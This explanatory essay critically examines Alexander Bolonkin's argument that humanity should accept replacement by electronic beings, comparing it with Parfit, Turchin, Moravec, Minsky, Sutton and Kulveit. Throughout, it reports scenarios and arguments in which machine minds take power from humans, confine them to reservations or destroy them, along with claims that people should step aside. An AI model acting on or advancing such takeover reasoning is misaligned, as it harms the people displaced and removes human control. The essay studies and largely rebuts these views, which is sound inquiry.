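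Dubrovsky does not reject cybernetic immortality. He compares it to space travel when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky proposed it around 1900, as a distant but scientific goal. He accepts that different materials can perform the same functions, an idea he traces to Alan Turing, so a non-biological system could in principle be conscious. Such a system might be simpler than a brain, because living tissue needs enormous redundancy to be reliable. He and Bolonkin therefore agree that a person can outlive the body, but they disagree about what engineers must reproduce.

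Dubrovsky's comparison with a book is a little unfair to Bolonkin, whose definition includes programs of thinking that he expected the E-brain to run. The duplicate in the storehouse is inactive, like a book, but the E-being walking on the sea floor would be running those programs.

*Killed by Bad Philosophy*, which defends survival through preserved brain circuitry, offers a thought experiment that also supports Bolonkin. A doctor proposes to cool a patient's brain until its activity stops, wait an hour, and warm it up again. Surgeons already do something like this in certain heart operations, and the patients wake up as themselves. The brain is as inert as a book during that hour, so an inert structure can evidently preserve a person, provided that something restarts it in the right way.

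Dubrovsky's point still applies because of the qualifier "in the right way". A neurologist writing for The NESS (2007), the New England Skeptical Society, likewise sees no reason why a machine couldn't be conscious, but adds that information is not enough without a structure that processes it properly. A faithful copy of the brain's organisation might meet this condition. Bolonkin's preferred route copies only what the person took in and did, then looks for rules that would produce the same decisions. Those rules could reproduce every decision and still run on a system with nothing like an Ego-system. Bolonkin's plan is more practical because it doesn't require reading the brain, but this also leaves it more open to Dubrovsky's objection.

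### One original and two copies

Suppose the copy is perfect and conscious. A machine records the dictator's brain without harming it and loads the recording into two E-beings, A and B. The next day, A is giving orders in the capital, B is on a ship to Mars, and the dictator is still dying in bed.

A and B can't both be the dictator, because they would then be the same person. They are in different places and are learning different things, and an accident could destroy either while the other carried on. A and B have equal claims to be him, since they came from the same recording, but the man in bed has a better claim than either.

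Bolonkin might answer that a person is a pattern, which can exist in several copies as a novel does. But by Tuesday the three hold different information. If a person were exactly the information in a brain, the dictator himself would be a different person from the one he was on Monday. The definition therefore needs to allow for gradual change, but then A and B are equally good continuations of him, and the puzzle is still unsolved.

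This difficulty matters because Bolonkin's plan depends on duplicates. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, points out that uploaded minds could split into different identities as well as be restored from backups. Drozdek (2015) raises the same difficulty against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also thought immortality would be a matter of making frequent backups.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that what we care about in survival does not require identity. According to Parfit, what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person today with someone tomorrow. The dictator has this relation to both A and B. If A alone would have been as good as survival, it would be strange if adding B, who does nothing to A, made the outcome as bad as death.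 The dictator can therefore have what matters twice over, even though neither E-being is him.

Parfit also discusses a case very like that of the man in bed. A scanner sends a traveller's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but the scanner leaves the original on Earth with a fatally damaged heart. He concludes that dying in these circumstances is about as good as ordinary survival.

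Many people cannot accept this, because the traveller will live through his own last days and none of the replica's later ones. Parfit would say that he is wrong to be so troubled, but Bolonkin's customers would be paying to avoid that death. A recording method that spares the brain makes the difficulty obvious, because the customer is still alive afterwards. Replacing the brain bit by bit might avoid the difficulty, since there would never be a second person, but neither of Bolonkin's two routes works that way.

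### The forecasts

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal (2013) calls a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to think that future observations will confirm or refute it. Bolonkin's forecasts of dates and prices meet that standard better than most writing about immortality, and they can now be checked.

The promise of immortality by 2020 did not come true. Nobody has yet moved a human mind to a chip, and Bolonkin died on 25 December 2020.

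His price forecast did much better. His human-equivalent chip needed to run at only one teraflop, or a trillion operations a second. Supercomputers of about that speed cost $55 million to $85 million when he was writing. He expected the chip and an artificial body together to cost $1,000 to $5,000 between 2020 and 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5060, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in May 2025 at $299 and performs about 19 trillion operations a second, or about $16 per teraflop. Supercomputer ratings use more precise arithmetic, but AMD's Radeon VII, which sold for $699 in 2019, could do over three trillion of those more precise operations a second.

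Even the body is nearly available. In July 2025, the Chinese company Unitree announced the R1, a small humanoid robot priced at $5,900. It can walk and turn cartwheels, but its battery lasts about an hour.

The word "equivalent" is the problem. On Hilbert and López's much higher estimate of the brain's speed, matching a brain would take 100,000 teraflops. At $16 per teraflop, the graphics cards alone would cost about $1.6 million. That price will probably fall too, but cheaper chips don't help anyone obtain the information meant to go on them.

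Dubrovsky thought Bolonkin's date far too optimistic. In an article that appeared in English in January 2013, he saw grounds to hope for a breakthrough within 10 to 15 years, or by about 2028, in understanding how the brain produces subjective reality. Neuroscientists still disagree about the basic mechanism. In 2025 a large group of them, the Cogitate Consortium, published a direct test of two leading theories of consciousness, and the results contradicted important parts of both.

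## Whether humanity should accept its replacement

Towards the end of the 1999 article, Bolonkin writes that humanity has completed its historical mission and that "People must leave with dignity." He says they should not cling to their existence or obstruct the electronic society, and that the animals and plants will have to go with them.

This advice doesn't follow from the forecasts alone. Someone could accept them all and still think that people ought to resist for as long as they can. Bolonkin therefore also needs to show that the outcome is good, or that people have a duty to allow it.

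### Nature's purpose and the Super Brain

Bolonkin treats increasing complexity as both the basic law of nature and its purpose. In his view, each level exists to produce the next, and if it then disappears, that is "of no great concern". He argues that once computers match the human brain, people will have served their purpose, and neither nature nor God will need them.

Electronic civilization is one level in this scheme, and something more complex will arise from it. Bolonkin thought that if the universe is finite, the series might end with a Super Brain, which he called God, that controls the laws of nature. He also expected the universe to collapse in about ten billion years, and thought the Super Brain would know enough by then to escape and preserve the knowledge of all civilizations. Most cosmologists now expect the universe to keep expanding.

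The same law would require E-beings to step aside when the next level arrived. The dictator who copied himself into chips to live forever would then be one of the lower minds. Bolonkin doesn't mention this when he promises the dictator immortality.

Bolonkin offers humanity the consolation that we may be the first in the galaxy, or even in the universe, to create an electronic civilization. He reasons that E-beings could colonise the nearest stars within 1,000 years, so an older electronic civilization would already have come here and enslaved us. But the absence of visitors is hard to reconcile with his law that complexity always rises wherever conditions hold steady. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, most of them billions of years old, so under this law other planets should have produced E-beings long ago. Perhaps life hardly ever starts, or E-beings prefer to stay at home.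 But if some step between life and electronic civilization often fails, our own replacement may not be inevitable.

### Whether the inevitable is good

Bolonkin says that attempts to slow technology will always fail. If this were certain, he wouldn't need to tell people not to make obstacles, because the obstacles would change nothing. His advice matters only if resistance could at least delay the replacement. A delay might be very valuable, just as medical treatment is valuable even though every patient eventually dies. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, a delay of one century would allow about 13 billion more people to be born.

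A hopeless struggle can make an ending worse, so a dying patient may sensibly refuse a painful treatment that would gain her a week. Perhaps Bolonkin had something like this in mind when he wrote of dignity. But the patient weighs the pain against the extra week and chooses for herself, whereas Bolonkin chooses for everyone without comparing the harms and benefits of resisting.

Bolonkin's own examples also count against him. He attributes the European conquest of the Americas to better ships and guns, and he predicts that E-beings will put us on reservations like those of the Native Americans. Even if the conquest was inevitable once the ships existed, it was a catastrophe for the people who lived there, and they had no duty to make room. Bolonkin seems to see this in another case, since he expects visitors from a more advanced world to be "cruel colonizers". If an advanced civilization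 can be cruel, its victory isn't good merely because it is advanced.

### Whether nature can give orders

Bolonkin's other reason is that slowing technology is "an action against Nature". John Stuart Mill addressed this kind of argument in his essay *Nature*, published in 1874. If "nature" means everything that happens, nobody can act against it, and a worldwide ban on computers would be natural too. If it means what happens without human interference, both computers and the ban are against nature. Bolonkin's argument depends on a third meaning, in which nature has purposes that people can act against.

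It is hard to see who would want humanity to fill the role Bolonkin gives it. The Super Brain doesn't exist yet, and his remark that the next universe will not create itself "as before" suggests that no earlier Super Brain designed ours. He does write that nature or God intended humanity for its role, but he gives no argument for such a God. Even a real tendency in nature would not oblige anyone to follow it. Couples who use contraception do nothing wrong, for example, even though natural selection favours bodies that reproduce.

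Bolonkin would face a problem if he dropped the talk of purpose and simply said that complexity is good. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay that first appeared on the blog No Set Gauge, explains what goes wrong when people choose such a word as their highest value. On one standard definition, a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Random noise scores highest, because no program much shorter than the noise can reproduce it. By that measure, a universe full of static would be better than one with people or Super Brains in it.

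The law that Wong and colleagues proposed uses functional information, which avoids this problem because it counts only arrangements that perform some function. But someone has to choose the function. A nerve gas deadlier than almost any other molecule has a great deal of functional information for killing, so the measure can't guide us until we have decided what is worth doing.

A better argument for machine successors would be that their lives might be good for them, perhaps far richer than ours. Bolonkin describes the E-beings' memory, power and freedom to travel but doesn't say whether they would enjoy any of it. If Dubrovsky is right that the electronic man would lack subjective reality, an electronic civilization could know everything without life being good for any of its members.

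### The conflicting fates of humans

Bolonkin's advice is also hard to assess because he describes four fates for the people he advises. The 1999 article opens with the destruction of all humanity but ends with three groups of survivors: "tens of hundreds" of people on reservations, a small elite of E-creatures and, once the price has fallen, most people in industrial countries.

The reservations and the first uploads are compatible because they concern different people. The total destruction of biological humanity can also be compatible with them if it comes last. In an earlier passage, Bolonkin calls the reservations "temporary quarters", and he expects E-creatures to dig up the whole surface of the Earth for minerals.

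Cheap immortality for most people in rich countries is much harder to reconcile with the takeover. Bolonkin expected the danger 20 to 30 years after he wrote, so the takeover and the sale of electronic chips and bodies would fall in roughly the same years. If the takeover came first, E-beings would have no obvious reason to sell these to people they were moving onto reservations. If the sales came first, hundreds of millions of former humans would belong to the electronic society from early on, many with parents and friends still in biological bodies. They might destroy their own families without pity, but Bolonkin's comparison with how people treat apes gives little reason to expect it.

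The most charitable consistent reading is that the powerful upload first, most people in industrial countries follow, and the rest of humanity dwindles on reservations and disappears. Most of the world would still be left out. About 1.4 billion of its 8 billion people live in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income. If those are Bolonkin's industrial countries, more than six billion people would get no chip and, with a few exceptions, no reservation. They would be the ones leaving with dignity, because the leaders and the rich would have uploaded.

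### The change of tone by 2019

The description of Bolonkin's 2011 book still calls the consequences of his law "disastrous", because a new civilization will replace humanity. In the 2019 summary of his text on electronic resurrection, the transition is gradual and beneficial, and E-beings should respect the people who made them. The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation that repeated the summary on its blog, describes a future in which uploading and advanced technology turn people into gods. In 1999, Bolonkin had instead identified God with the Super Brain and described humans as a step towards it.

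Bolonkin concedes a lot by allowing that E-beings can respect their makers. In 1999 he wrote that people feel no gratitude to their direct ancestors, and that it would be naive to expect better from a higher civilization. If E-beings can respect humans, higher minds don't have to treat lower ones as people have treated apes, which weakens one of his main arguments that E-beings are a danger to humanity.

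But "should" is weaker than "will", and the summary is in someone else's words, so it is hard to tell how far Bolonkin had changed his mind. The subject may explain part of the difference, because a plan to bring back outstanding people from the past depends on E-beings caring about the dead.

### Fyodorov and Turchin

In that late text Bolonkin cites Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Russian Christian philosopher who believed that the living have a duty to resurrect their ancestors by scientific means. Fyodorov imagined finding and reassembling the dust of their bodies, according to IEET's *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*. He wanted to bring everybody back, and he disliked the kind of progress in which each generation thinks itself superior to its parents. The 1999 article describes something close to that kind of progress, in which each level may discard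 the one that produced it.

Bolonkin's 1999 article cites Valentin Turchin for a 1995 dialogue on "metasystem transitions", in which several systems combine under a new level of control. The idea is central to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin and Cliff Joslyn dated October 1989. *Kybernetes* published the first part as *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990), nine years before Bolonkin's article appeared in the same journal.

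The manifesto describes much the same sequence of levels as Bolonkin's law, from self-copying molecules through multicellular organisms to intelligent ones and human society. It even defines God as the highest level of control in the universe. But Turchin and Joslyn draw a very different conclusion. Cells that join to form an animal still take in food and divide, and the animal lives through them. Turchin and Joslyn want people to join into immortal "super-beings" in a similar way, by free choice and without losing their creative freedom. They see no sense in killing humans, because human creativity now drives evolution.

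Turchin and Joslyn expect super-beings to control the universe, while people who decline to join them carry on as "human plankton". The phrase is rude and these people's prospects are modest, but they survive. One can therefore believe in ever higher levels without accepting Bolonkin's conclusion, as the writer he cites does.

### Successors as children

In *The Age of Robots*, the American roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) thought humanity might produce a "worthy successor" in machine form, though one could equally say that humanity would have transformed itself. He was much more confident than Bolonkin that people could stay in charge on Earth. He argued that engineers could build robots that enjoy serving, just as evolution has produced worker ants. Robot companies would have human laws built into their programming, and voters would tax them to pay everyone a pension. He called this the long,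 comfortable retirement of the "original-model human race".

Anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment. In space, the built-in laws would gradually weaken, and stronger minds would absorb weaker ones. Moravec thought humans who stayed too long on Earth before converting might routinely be absorbed. The comfortable retirement thus protects people only while they stay on Earth and the minds in space leave it alone.

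In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and brains until they became machines, so he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". Bolonkin also expected some people to become machines, but he kept the division and expected most of humanity to lose out.

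Minsky also tried out his ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and about outliving their friends. The polls were informal, but they are a problem for Bolonkin, who clearly expects the answer "nobody" when he asks who would refuse the electronic man's advantages.

Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them, would kill billions of people. If he was right, few people would follow Bolonkin's advice to accept their replacement peacefully.

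### Richard Sutton

Among today's defenders of succession, the computer scientist Richard Sutton comes closest to Bolonkin's argument. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable, all of which Bolonkin could have accepted: no single authority runs the world, researchers will find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

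Bolonkin and Sutton differ about what drives the change. Bolonkin bases his whole argument on self-copying, while Sutton thinks designed minds mark the end of an age in which copying produced most of the interesting things in the world. Sutton also leaves more room for choice. He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, and says that change should be voluntary.

He is sometimes less guarded. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that the outcome of creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". In a talk of February 2026, *The future of AI*, he went from calling AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development to saying that people should embrace it with courage and pride. This step has the same gap as Bolonkin's argument, because even if an event is inevitable, we can't tell whether to embrace it, prepare for it or regret it until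 we know what it will do to people.

| Thinker | Who succeeds us? | Is it inevitable? | What happens to living people? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolonkin in 1999 | E-beings, a few of them former humans | Yes | Four conflicting fates | People should accept it |
| Turchin and Joslyn | People joined into super-beings | No, evolution could reach a dead end | Most remain as they are | Yes, if people join freely |
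| Moravec | Robots and former humans | Likely | Long retirement on Earth, with risks later | Mostly |
| Minsky | Our "mind-children" | He expects it | They can become machines | Yes, if we manage it well |
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans | Yes | Change should be voluntary | It can be |

Only Turchin and Fyodorov have a documented link to Bolonkin. Moravec and Minsky published before him and in English, so he may well have read them, but neither is in the short reference list of the 1999 article, which also omits his Russian sources. There is no sign that Sutton knew Bolonkin's work.

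### Consent

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is about current successionists, not Bolonkin, but one of its objections applies to any version of the idea. Most people want their children to inherit the future. Kulveit argues that because successionism denies them this, its supporters would mainly have to use force or trickery, and neither would make the result legitimate. He also thinks claims to know the "arc of history" deserve immediate suspicion, because every genocidal ideology has made them.

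The second point is more a warning than a refutation, since somebody could be right about where history is going. The first point is stronger because it doesn't depend on humans being better than machines or on machines being unconscious, and it would still apply if the successors turned out to be wonderful.

Sutton replies that people should not feel entitled to always have things their way just because humans came first. Children grow up with values that seem strange to their grandparents, and no generation gets to decide the future. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also thinks treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Moravec had few qualms about this because he thought the robots would enjoy their work.

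Sutton is right that nobody is entitled to control the distant future, but a person can object to losing her home or her life without claiming that control. Likewise, parents can accept that their children will hold strange opinions without agreeing that the children may get rid of them.

A reader who commented on the No Set Gauge essay replied that someone might one day come to know an AI so compassionate and intelligent that he prefers it to any children he might have, and lets it continue as his descendant. If everyone freely made this choice, AI would replace humanity without force or trickery. Kulveit could accept that, since he allows that a much wiser humanity might decide to hand over control. The remaining dispute is whether succession should wait for such a decision.

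Bolonkin's scenario of a dictator who finishes the E-brain in secret fails Kulveit's test, because by the time ordinary people hear that they should leave with dignity, nobody needs their agreement.

### The record of reception

Few people seem to have responded to Bolonkin's case in print. The most direct response comes from Dubrovsky, who lists him among the "major scientists" who support cybernetic immortality, alongside Turchin, Joslyn, Kurzweil, Moravec and the sociologist William Bainbridge, but singles out Bolonkin's version as too simple. Dubrovsky was discussing whether a chip could hold a person, and did not address the claim that humanity should step aside.

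Dubrovsky wrote in support of Russia 2045, the movement behind the 2045 Initiative, which by his count already had more than 15,000 followers. The Initiative listed Bolonkin as an expert and shared his interest in artificial bodies and uploading. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) describes its plan to move a living brain into a robot first and upload the mind later. But Dubrovsky hoped that cybernetic immortality would save human civilization from war and ecological crisis, whereas Bolonkin had argued in 1999 that humanity should make way for its electronic successors. The Initiative's listing of Bolonkin is therefore not evidence that the movement agreed with him about succession.

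Most of the remaining record consists of notices on futurist sites, such as the Lifeboat blog, which repeat his ideas without testing them. Reviews of the 2011 book are hard to find, if any exist. On Open Library, a public catalogue where readers can rate books, it has no ratings and nobody has marked it as read. Few people log technical books there, so this is weak evidence that the book drew little attention, but it is consistent with the other findings.

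Interest in the idea has grown. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 about building an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When one speaker suggested that AI could remain just a tool, the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.
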